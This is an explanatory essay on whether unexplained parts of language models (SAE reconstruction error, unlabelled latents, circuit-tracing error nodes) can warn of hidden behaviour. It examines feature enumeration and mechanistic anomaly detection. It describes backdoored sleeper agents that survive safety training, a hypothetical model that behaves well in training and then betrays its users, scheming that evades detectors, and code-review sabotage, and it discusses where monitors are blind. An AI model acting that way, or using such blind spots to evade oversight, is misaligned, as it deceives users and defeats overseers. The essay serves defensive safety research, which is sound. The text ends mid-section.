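# Unexplained parts of a language model as a warning of hidden behaviour

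## What counts as unexplained inside a language model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity to explain how the model produces its output. The most common tools for language models split this activity into many small components and attach a meaning to as many of them as possible. Some activity always remains unexplained, because some components have no meaning that anyone can find and the components do not capture all of the activity. A model may also have tendencies that ordinary testing does not show and that it does not report when asked. The question is whether the unexplained activity could warn of such hidden behaviour.

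Suppose an auditor has to approve a new model for release. She has a dictionary of 65,536 components for it, the size chosen for auditing open models in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026). Most components have a sensible label, such as "French text" or "recipes". A few thousand have no label, or have one that fails when she checks it against new text. The model has passed its behavioural tests. Whether these few thousand components are a reason to worry depends first on what "unexplained" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

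### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network takes a long list of numbers, adds its own numbers to those in the list, and passes the list on. This list is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is an activation. In the models Wu and Che studied, which have seven to nine billion parameters, the list has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

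Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore usually look for features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that the model represents internally. They commonly assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, as set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Under this assumption, an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each feature, and each vector's length depends on how strongly its feature is present.

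A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which forces some directions to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a simple case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength *t*, then measuring the activation along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. If all three features are active at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if no feature were active. So the arrangement works as long as few features are active at once. This property, called sparsity, also gives someone studying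 the model a chance of recovering the features.

### How a sparse autoencoder takes an activation apart

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to undo the superposition. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, store its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes

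$$z(x) = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big)$$

and the decoder turns the result back into an activation:

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z(x) + b_{dec}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ come out of training. Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction which that latent contributes. A latent is a candidate for a feature. It may match one that the model uses, or it may not. Training minimises

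$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + S(z)$$

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the penalty $S$, together with the function $\sigma$, keeps most latents at zero.

SAE designs differ in how they keep most latents at zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) penalised the summed strength of the latents. A TopK SAE has no penalty, and instead its $\sigma$ keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, and training adds a fixed penalty for every latent that exceeds its threshold.

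Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. It was below 300 in all three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained, the largest of which had about 34 million latents to choose from. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, with the spread of the activations around their mean $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

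The sums run over many tokens. A value of 0 means the SAE reconstructs the activations perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than guessing the mean every time. Wu and Che write the same ratio for a single activation, a version that is easy to work out by hand.

Take an activation with three numbers, $x = (3.8, 3.4, 2)$, and an SAE with four latents, whose directions are

- A = (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- B = (0, 0, 1)
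- C = (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- D = (−1, 0, 0)

In this example, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the offsets are zero, and $\sigma$ keeps the two largest values. The dot product of $x$ with each direction is 5 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and −3.8 for D. The SAE keeps A and B, so L0 for this token is 2. The decoder adds 5A = (3, 4, 0) and 2B = (0, 0, 2), giving the rebuilt vector (3, 4, 2). The error vector is (0.8, −0.6, 0), with squared length 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. If the mean activation is (1.8, 1.4, 1), then $x$ differs from it by (2, 2, 1), which has squared length 9. The FVU is 1/9, or about 0.11.

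The error in this example is exactly the direction C. The dictionary contains C, and C may have a good label, but the SAE left it out because only two latents can be active at once. An error vector therefore holds whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct for a given input, which can include things the auditor already understands. The vector's length also doesn't show how much it matters. Shi and colleagues point out that squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can differ substantially from the direction's effect on what the model does.

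### Where the labels come from

An SAE's latents come without labels, so someone has to examine what activates each one. With 65,536 latents, another language model usually does this, which is called automated interpretability. The approach goes back to OpenAI's 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations for every neuron in the much older GPT-2.

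Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for describing SAE latents. They ran the model and its SAE over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each latent fired. They then showed a language model forty short passages in which the latent was active, with the tokens that activated it marked, and had it describe the latent. A scoring model received only the description and had to predict the latent's behaviour on other text. In simulation, the oldest test of this kind, the scoring model predicts the latent's strength at every token. In detection it predicts only which passages activate the latent, and in fuzzing it judges whether the marks in a passage are on the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing the descriptions at $200 per million latents, so the auditor could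 describe her whole dictionary for about $13.

A good score means that the description predicts when the latent fires, but it doesn't measure what the model does with the latent. Templeton and colleagues found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience, lying and backdoors in computer code. They warned against reading much into the existence of the last two, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A latent labelled as deception therefore doesn't prove that the model deceives, and the reliability of the labels is open to dispute.

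### Four meanings of "unexplained"

The auditor's blank entries are unexplained in the simplest sense, because nobody has a convincing description of those latents. An alarm based on them would measure how many are active on a given input, or how strongly. That measurement would partly reflect the labelling procedure. A latent may lack a label only because nothing in the sampled text activated it. In one SAE with 131,000 latents, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% never fired on their ten million tokens. The figure was 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. Other latents have a simple role that the procedure misses because it looks for patterns in the input. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. No simple property of the input predicts when it fires, so it gets a poor detection score, although its effect on the output is easy to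 describe.

Even if an auditor labelled every entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the reconstruction error would remain, because the labels cover only the rebuilt vector. Engels and colleagues call the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained its "dark matter". An alarm based on it would measure how badly the dictionary fits a particular activation compared with what is normal for that model. The measure could be either the length of the error vector or the fraction of variance unexplained for a single token. An unusual input would probably fit worse whether or not the model is hiding anything, because the SAE learned its dictionary from a particular body of text.

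Researchers use "dark matter" in another sense in circuit tracing, where they follow the computation behind one output step by step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced some of a model's layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict those layers' output. Its predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt they added the difference back as a fixed term to make the substitute match the original output exactly. They then drew a graph of which components influenced which others in producing that output. The added terms appear in the graph as error nodes, which feed other nodes but receive no input, so the graph cannot show what produced them.

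Two scores summarise how much of such a graph rests on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence from prompt to output that runs through interpretable components. The completeness score measures how much of the input to each important node comes from such components, so it gives partial credit for paths that are only partly interpretable. An alarm based on the shortfall in either score would measure how much of the influence on a particular output has no traceable origin. This measure is closer to behaviour than the length of an error vector, because it excludes errors that no later step uses.

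Error nodes, which represent computation the method fails to explain, can be a misleading warning. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. An alarm based on error nodes would have flagged a model that was behaving well. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, so the gaps this leaves in the explanation don't appear as error nodes. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a component for tokens that follow "(b)" but didn't show how the model had picked 1945 as the right year.

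The remaining sense of the word depends on a comparison with other models. Wu and Che trained one dictionary jointly on a panel of four open models and had its latents described once. To audit a fifth model, they kept those latents fixed and fitted only a new decoder, which tries to rebuild the fifth model's activations from the panel's latents. They then trained a second SAE on whatever the new decoder could not rebuild. In symbols, if $z_A$ holds the strengths of the panel's latents, $h$ is the new model's activation and $D$ is the new decoder, the second SAE learns from

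$$r = h - D\,z_A$$

Wu and Che call the latents in the remainder "panel-uncovered". An alarm based on them would measure how far the new model departs from the panel, but a panel-uncovered latent can still have a clear and accurate description. Wu and Che also note that a mechanism shared by every panel member counts as normal and does not appear in the remainder. If all four reference models had picked up the same flaw from similar training data, the audit would miss it in the fifth.

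The published figures for dark matter cannot be converted into one another. Shi and colleagues gathered them and found that they measured three separate things. Some were shares of the variance in the activations, others were shares of the influence in a traced graph, and one was the share of prompts for which the researchers judged their own explanation satisfying. Saying that 40% of a model is dark matter therefore has no definite meaning without stating what the 40% is a percentage of.

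### The behaviour the alarm is for

The clearest example of hidden behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoored language models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave normally until the trigger appears and then pursue a malicious objective. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive standard safety training, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better and so hide the behaviour more effectively.

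Behavioural tests are unlikely to expose such a model unless a tester happens on the trigger. An alarm that runs while the model is in use could in principle do better, because anyone who sets off the backdoor has to put the trigger into the input, and the resulting activity can then be inspected. Only experiments can show whether that activity looks unexplained in any of the four senses.

Researchers train flaws into some models on purpose, so that they know in advance what is hidden there. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposed these "in vitro demonstrations" of dangerous failures, partly to learn which techniques catch deception when it is certainly present. The post also describes a trade-off. Deliberately training in a flaw proves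 that the behaviour is possible, but evidence about how likely it is to arise has to come from more realistic training, in which the developers are trying to avoid it.

The usual score for a detector in these experiments is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three bad inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two good ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the bad input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, for an AUROC of about 0.83. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) also uses AUROC to grade labels, by measuring how well a description separates text that activates a latent from text that does not. AUROC does not account for how rare the bad cases are. If one input in a million is bad, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 can still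 be wrong nearly every time it flags an input.

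## The case for a complete inventory of features

Behavioural tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the inputs a language model might receive. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just twenty tokens, and a single phrase may trigger a backdoor. Testing alone therefore can't show that a model will never deceive its users. A complete inventory is meant to avoid this problem by replacing a question about all inputs with a question about all of the model's features. There may be a great many features, but someone could in principle go through them one by one.

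In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed a complete inventory of features as a way to gain confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. The inventory would provide "a universal quantifier over the fundamental units of neural network computation". A universal quantifier is the "for all" of logic. They hoped researchers could use it to work towards showing that certain kinds of mechanism exist nowhere in a network, and to catch "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody has thought to test for.

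Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, returned to the idea in an informal essay. As Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains, machine learning normally deals in averages over some distribution $D$ of inputs, while a claim such as "a model will never lie" concerns the worst case. In symbols, a developer can usually show something like

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\text{harm}(x)] \approx 0$$

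but wants to show

$$\forall x:\ \text{harm}(x) = 0$$

where $x$ can be unlike anything in the tests. Olah thought that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over". He also called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said that it had a significant chance of not working.

Both works give a reason not to rely on searching directly for signs of deception, though that would be simpler. Elhage and colleagues point out that superposition gives unrelated features overlapping directions, so an activation can resemble known examples of deception by accident. Olah worries that researchers may find illusory support for whatever they look for. For example, an image model may have a detector for dog heads in one layer and detectors for snouts, fur and eyes in the layer before it. Someone who searches the earlier layer for a dog detector will seem to find one, because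 snouts, fur and eyes together predict a dog very well. A list of features built without a hypothesis in mind is supposed to avoid both mistakes.

### The argument and its fallback

Neither work sets the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Features carry all of the model's behaviour.
2. Researchers can list all of the features.
3. An auditor can judge whether each feature is safe.
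4. Every harmful behaviour needs at least one feature that she would judge unsafe.

If these hold, and the auditor goes through the whole list $F$ without finding an unsafe feature, then the model has no harmful behaviour:

$$\big(\forall f \in F:\ \text{safe}(f)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \big(\forall x:\ \neg\,\text{harm}(x)\big)$$

With a complete inventory of a model's features, an auditor would only have to check the features on the list to reach a conclusion that holds for every possible input. No amount of behavioural testing can guarantee this. The auditor wouldn't have to guess a backdoor's trigger, or even suspect that there is a backdoor, because the feature that recognises the trigger would be on the list.

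Suppose the auditor's list of features is incomplete, but she has cleared every feature on it. By the fourth premise, any remaining harmful behaviour must involve an unsafe feature she hasn't seen, which must be in the unexplained remainder. She therefore can't certify the model until she has dealt with the remainder. This is the weak claim, and it follows from the premises.

There is also a strong claim, which is that a large or odd remainder is evidence that the model is hiding something. The weak claim does not imply it. Say the auditor starts with a 1% chance that the model contains one unsafe feature, and her list covers 70% of the features. She checks them all and finds nothing. If the unsafe feature was as likely to be on the list as any other, the chance that it exists is now

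$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.3}{0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.3} \approx 0.003$$

or about 0.3%. All of this remaining risk is in the remainder, just as the weak claim says, but the auditor has less reason to worry than when she started.

The remainder is evidence of a threat only if remainders like it are more common in models with hidden behaviour than in models without. Its size is a doubtful sign because it depends partly on the tool. Training a much smaller dictionary on the same model would normally leave a larger remainder without making the model any more dangerous. An odd remainder might be better evidence, but judging it odd requires a standard of comparison, which is the starting point for anomaly detection. The enumeration argument by itself supports only the weak claim, and even that depends on premises that critics dispute.

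### Do features carry all of the behaviour?

There is good evidence that language models represent many things as directions in activation space. Researchers have found directions for landmarks, languages and bugs in code, and they can often change a model's output by adding or removing one. Enumeration requires more than this, because a claim about everything in a model is false if there is a single exception. The model must represent everything relevant to its behaviour as a direction, and each direction must have one meaning that a person can understand. Sceptics within interpretability, some of whom train SAEs themselves, call this the strong feature hypothesis.

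One objection is that a language model could have directions that correspond to nothing in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter of the repetitions. The counter has a simple job, but it doesn't correspond to anything the program takes in or puts out, so one can understand it only by understanding the program. An inventory would include directions like this, but their entries would probably be blank.

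A more serious objection is that a system can know or pursue something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose a move because it searched many moves ahead and found that this move led to better positions on average. One could find the choice inside the program, but the reason for it is spread across the whole search. Similarly, bacteria behave as if they were trying to spread their genes, but nothing inside a bacterium represents that aim. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of representation tacit. If a language model's tendency to mislead people were tacit, it would come from many small dispositions acting together, and a complete list of features might have no entry for it.

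These examples show that the strong hypothesis could be false, but not that it is false of language models. Few people expect to find a literal chess-style search inside one. A defender of the hypothesis could add that a model probably needs some representation of its testers, or of being watched, to hide a behaviour from them, and that a complete inventory would include this representation. That seems plausible for a model that schemes deliberately. The argument is weaker for a backdoor, which only has to recognise a trigger.

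How much the objection matters depends on the auditor's goal. Finding an example of something worrying only requires that models represent many worrying things explicitly, while guaranteeing that nothing worrying exists requires the strong hypothesis to be true.

### Can researchers list all of the features?

If each neuron represented one feature, the number of features would be known in advance, but with superposition it isn't. Elhage and colleagues noted that anyone extracting features from an ordinary model must decide how many to look for, and said they often imagined an infinite number of features with importance approaching zero.

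Two years later, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah made a rough estimate of the amount of "dark matter", meaning the number of features too rare for a dictionary to resolve. An SAE trained on the company's model Claude had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred of these. This suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah thought that the great majority of features might be very rare, and that resolving those rarer than some threshold might be effectively impossible without a breakthrough.

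The estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each thing it has learned about, which is one of the things the sceptics doubt. A model might store a coffee shop as a combination of more general features. Still, the note is a striking concession from someone who had hoped for a complete list. Olah adds that rare features matter less. This is reasonable if the goal is to explain typical behaviour, but a feature that responds to a secret trigger would be among the rarest.

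A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily bring the list of features closer to completion. Suppose a model represents coloured shapes using three features for colour and three for shape. A dictionary with six latents could find exactly these. One with nine might instead learn a separate latent for every combination, such as "red circle" or "red square". It would reconstruct the activations well but wouldn't show that the model represents colour and shape separately. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one latent for each data point in its training set, and the list would be complete but useless. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a good reconstruction that she has the right list.

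Some features may also be hard to list because of their shape. In the same set of notes, Olah discusses features that occupy several dimensions. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between its representations of Tuesday and Wednesday, then the days of the week may form a continuous curve, and treating every point on the curve as a feature would make the list infinite. Olah expected most interpretability work to adapt to this with little change, and an inventory could have one entry for the whole curve. However, SAEs break the curve into separate directions instead, and Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* argues that the full meaning is clear only when one understands the parts together. An auditor who reads the dictionary one latent at a time could see only harmless fragments. Each SAE design also makes its own assumption about how models encode features, and Kempner Institute's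 *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* asks whether this biases SAEs towards finding only a subset of the concepts a model uses.

### Can an auditor judge each feature?

Researchers have already found more features than people can read. Templeton and colleagues called the exploration of their millions of features an important open problem. Olah had hoped that structure would help. Features often come in families, such as "token X in language Y", where the same pattern repeats with different values of X and Y. This structure might make a model understandable, just as structure makes a large database understandable despite its many entries. An auditor could then judge a family at once, provided that every member behaves like the others.

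The other solution is to have language models write the descriptions. At the $200 per million latents that Paulo and colleagues reported, basic descriptions of 1.3 billion features would cost about $260,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. Closer examination costs more. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of explaining features in detail as prohibitively high and limits its framework to features related to safety.

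*Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* raises a problem that money can't solve. An auditor cares most about features such as "intent to carry out a harmful plan", which almost by definition rarely activate when a model is behaving well. Automated labelling relies on examples of text that activates a feature, so it has the fewest examples for the features whose labels matter most. A feature that activates once in a hundred million tokens would have roughly a one in ten chance of appearing at all in the sample that Paulo and colleagues used.

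This gives some support to the worry about the remainder, because it suggests that dangerous features are missing or unlabelled more often than others. In the earlier calculation, suppose the auditor's list covers 70% of features overall but only 10% of features as rare as the dangerous one. Clearing the whole list then reduces the risk only from 1% to about 0.9%. However, harmless rare features go missing for the same reason. Unless dangerous features make up a larger share of the rare ones in some models than in others, a blank entry still doesn't distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one.

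### Does harm need a feature that an auditor would notice?

Elhage and colleagues recognised in their original proposal that a list of features would not be enough, because safety depends on how the features are connected. They say in a footnote that looking for a feature that represents deception "isn't quite what we want", because any model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too. They suggest the subtler claim that none of the features for deceptive behaviour take part in certain circuits, which are groups of connected features that together carry out a computation.

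The same point leads to the objection that harmless features can combine into harmful behaviour. For example, a model that reviews code might have one feature representing that the code belongs to a competitor, another representing a security flaw, and a third representing that the user wants a short answer. None of these alone would worry an auditor. But if the model's weights connect them so that it leaves security flaws out of short reviews of a competitor's code, it is sabotaging the competitor. To rule this out by checking combinations, the auditor would have to look at about 2.1 billion pairs in a dictionary of 65,536 latents, or 47 trillion groups of three.

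She could ignore most of these, because most features have little effect on one another. Also, a model that sabotages reviews might form a separate feature for doing so, which a complete list would include. Experiments would have to test whether models do this, but the fourth premise assumes the answer.

Grosse (2024), in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, shows what relying on this premise would involve. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting, and ASL-4 is one of the risk levels Anthropic assigns to its models. The sketches are not an official plan, and Grosse says none of them fully succeeds. The sketch based on interpretability rests on the claim that the model could not sabotage the organisation without triggering a monitor for high-concern features. If these features fire more than a handful of times, the developer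 withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

Evidence for this claim would come from ablation, which means switching a feature off and seeing what changes. If a model organism trained to commit sabotage can no longer do it without a certain feature, that feature was necessary for that model. A different model, or the same model in a new situation, might still reach the same result through other features. The evidence would be much stronger if one feature turned out to be necessary in many different and realistic model organisms, and if researchers had found it without tuning their search on the sabotage itself. That would be a strong reason to trust a monitor for that feature, but it wouldn't show that the monitor covers every way a model could cause harm.

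### What a partial list can do

All four premises are doubtful, at least in the form a guarantee requires. Defenders of dictionaries can reply that a partial list is still useful. In the first calculation above, checking 70% of the features removed about 70% of the risk. A list can also show an auditor something she would not have thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues use this to explain the mixed record of SAEs in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones, and they include auditing and safety among the uses.

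This saves part of the original hope, since catching unknown unknowns was one of the reasons for wanting a list, but it gives up the "for all". A dictionary helps the auditor if it turns up a surprising feature, even if it misses others. If it turns up nothing, she learns only as much as its coverage of dangerous features allows, and she doesn't know that coverage. Elhage and colleagues considered and rejected a plan to understand a model only on narrow kinds of input, because useful statements about safety would need to hold for all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

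### How the programme has changed

Anthropic's researchers do not seem to have publicly withdrawn or restated the aim of enumerating features in 2025 or 2026, but they have continued to work with features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah uses "the language of features" to revisit an early paper on language models. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. This finding fits the criticism that a catalogue of features gives too little information about what the features do.

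The larger change is a new tool that describes activations in ordinary text instead of listing features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, object that sparse autoencoders can describe an activation only with a fixed vocabulary of latents, which can have "unpredictable coverage gaps". In their method, one modified copy of the language model turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, partly to look for things that the model represented but did not mention in its answers. They warn that the descriptions sometimes contain false details, so they look for themes that recur across neighbouring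 tokens.

This method also leaves a remainder, since its reconstructions capture 60% to 80% of the variance, a fraction of variance unexplained of 0.2 to 0.4. But its output is free text, so an auditor has no fixed set of entries to clear one by one and no blank labels to count. A claim about all features would therefore have no defined set of features to cover. Researchers at the company where the enumeration argument began use this tool to look for specific problems in specific activations.

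## The case for flagging departures from a known explanation

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares a model's activity with the model's own trusted behaviour. Researchers first collect inputs on which they are confident the model behaves well, and find an explanation for its output on them. They then flag any later output that this explanation does not account for. They don't have to understand every component or know in advance what bad behaviour would look like. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who helped develop the idea, about the hope that unusual activity inside a network could warn of a "treacherous turn", in which a system that has behaved well suddenly acts against its users.

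Under this approach, a latent in the auditor's dictionary is suspicious if it never fired on the trusted inputs and now contributes to an output, even if it has a good label. An unlabelled latent that fires throughout the trusted inputs is no reason for concern, even if nobody ever learns what it does.

### The diamond and the cameras

Paul Christiano set out the proposal in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out about a situation that people cannot check themselves.

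In Christiano's example, a diamond sits in a vault with several cameras pointed at it. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to use it to choose a plan for protecting the diamond. But the predicted images can be identical whether the diamond stays in the vault or a robber swaps it for a good fake or tampers with the cameras. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the general risk that people select actions because a model predicts good-looking results, with no way to tell which results are actually good.

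The owner starts with a set of situations in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault. The model's predictions for these situations follow a very specific pattern. Each image has millions of pixels, the views from different angles agree, and the diamond looks the same from one frame to the next. Christiano wants to explain this pattern using only the model's weights and the inputs, rather than by saying that training rewarded accuracy and real diamonds behave this way. If the model simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms, so the image stays the same. Call this explanation $\pi$.

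Now the owner considers a new plan, and the model again predicts that the diamond will appear on camera. The owner checks whether $\pi$ still explains the prediction. Suppose that in this case a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames. The image stays the same only because the robber made the fake to reflect light in the same way. The original atoms did not stay where they were, so $\pi$ fails and the owner rejects the plan. $\pi$ would fail even if the fake were a perfect copy, atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to produce the same arrangement.

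The general version starts with a number $f(x)$ that depends on the model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears. On the trusted set $D$ this number varies around an average, and on a new input $x^*$ it differs from that average by

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

The detector has to determine how much of this difference comes from the mechanisms that cause the ordinary variation on $D$. It looks for unusual processing, whereas an ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs. An input that looks ordinary but contains a backdoor's trigger may activate a mechanism that was never active before, and a strange input may be processed entirely by familiar mechanisms.

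ARC hoped that the same test would catch a deceptive model. For example, a model that predicts videos might have the goal of maximising the number of paperclips in the world. In training it predicts accurately because it has concluded that it will not survive otherwise. After release it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. The same parts of the model are active in both cases, but its outputs depend on its beliefs about the video during training and on what would help the rebellion after release. If a detector can tell these cases apart, the developers can shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case. Christiano admits that this may not be enough if the shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge the flagged case correctly.

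Backdoors offer a simple way to test such detectors, because they put two different mechanisms in one model. The detector is given the triggered input, so ARC expected this task to be far easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor without such an input.

### What an explanation has to do

The scheme needs explanations that a computer can find and apply by itself. Nobody expects to prove mathematically that a large network behaves as it does, so ARC has instead tried to formalise heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by treating things as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

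Mathematicians use such arguments to estimate how common twin primes are. These are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If $n$ being prime had no bearing on whether $n + 2$ is prime, about one number in 190 would begin such a pair. But large primes are odd, and when $n$ is odd so is $n + 2$, which doubles the estimate to one in 95. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes brings it to about one in 145, which is close to the true figure. The argument is not a proof, and a further connection between $n$ and $n + 2$ could always change the estimate.

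One can start with the distribution of a neural network's inputs and work through the layers, using the weights to estimate the average of each activation and how the activations vary together. The explanation of a behaviour is then, roughly, the set of connections that the estimate needs to match what the model does. The estimate is based on weights rather than samples because a deceptive model could pass any number of sampled tests, and a component inside it could look harmless on all of them. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at ARC gives the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

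Christiano mentions causal scrubbing, a method from the research group Redwood Research, as another candidate besides heuristic arguments. Researchers using it replace the activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs, then check whether the behaviour stays the same.

Neither approach requires a person to understand the explanation. Suppose researchers study the vault model only on inputs without tampering. They map the parts that affect the prediction and leave the others blank. On an input with tampering, one of the blank parts drives the prediction, so the map can't account for the result. This would be true even if the map had no labels, because the check uses only the connections between the parts. Researchers therefore don't need to label the parts, or to list and judge every feature as a complete inventory requires. They do need a set of inputs on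 which they can trust the model.

Cruder detectors use no explanation. They record statistics of the model's activations on trusted inputs and flag any input whose activations look different. For example, one can train an autoencoder on trusted activations and flag the inputs it reconstructs badly, which is the most direct way to use reconstruction error as an alarm. Wu and Che's reference atlases apply a similar idea to dictionaries, with other models as the standard. These methods treat an activation as a point in space and ignore how the model computed it, so they may miss a change of mechanism or flag a change unrelated to mechanism.

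### Deciding which reasons are normal

A real model probably has many reasons for predicting that the diamond will appear on camera. Even if no tampering occurs in the trusted set, the model may give it some small probability, so that the best explanation of its behaviour includes tampering. ARC proposed a cautious rule for this. The owner doesn't have to know which reasons are bad, but has to be confident that together they account for less than some small share $\varepsilon$ of the behaviour. If reason $k$ accounts for an amount $p_k$, then a set of reasons $S$ is "plausibly good" when

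$$\sum_{k \in S} p_k \ \ge\ (1 - \varepsilon) \sum_{k} p_k$$

The owner flags a new case if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

For example, suppose the diamond appears safe 60% of the time because nobody tried to steal it, 39.5% because the lock held, and 0.5% because a robber fed old footage to the cameras. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, any set of reasons that covers 99% of the cases must include the first two, and those two are enough by themselves. A new case in which the lock holds passes, since every such set includes the lock. A case with old footage is flagged, because the set containing only the first two reasons does not explain it.

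The rule would also have flagged the remaining 0.5% if it had instead come from a guard chasing the robber away, because it doesn't distinguish rare good reasons from rare bad ones. In Christiano's extreme example, a billion equally common and harmless reasons explain the behaviour and $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, so each reason looks as suspicious as tampering. He thought such false alarms would be mild and manageable. The rule also works only if $S$ picks out whole mechanisms. If $S$ could include or exclude individual cases arbitrarily, the test would be meaningless.

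### Deception that is already part of the explanation

A scheming model may behave well on the trusted inputs because it has worked out that good behaviour serves its aims. In that case, its scheming helps explain the trusted behaviour and belongs in $\pi$. When the model later betrays its users, it is still acting to advance its aims, so a detector that looks for new reasons may find none.

Supporters of the method answer with the cautious rule. Suppose that on every trusted input the model considers whether to be honest and concludes that it should. An explanation that replaces this deliberation with the fixed answer "be honest" would still account for everything the model did on the trusted set, so it is plausibly a good explanation. If the model later concludes that it should lie, this explanation no longer accounts for its output, and the rule raises a flag.

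This seems right if the deliberation always had the same result on the trusted set. It is less convincing if the model was already doing small harmful things there that nobody noticed. If those made up more than $\varepsilon$ of its behaviour, an explanation that left them out would no longer be plausibly good, so a similar act later would not be flagged. The reply also needs explanations detailed enough to distinguish honesty from betrayal. "The model did what served its aims" covers both, whereas an account of why honesty served its aims would have to include the fact that it couldn't yet get away with lying. Without a working definition of an explanation, it is hard to judge whether a method can find explanations that detailed.

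### Harmless novelty

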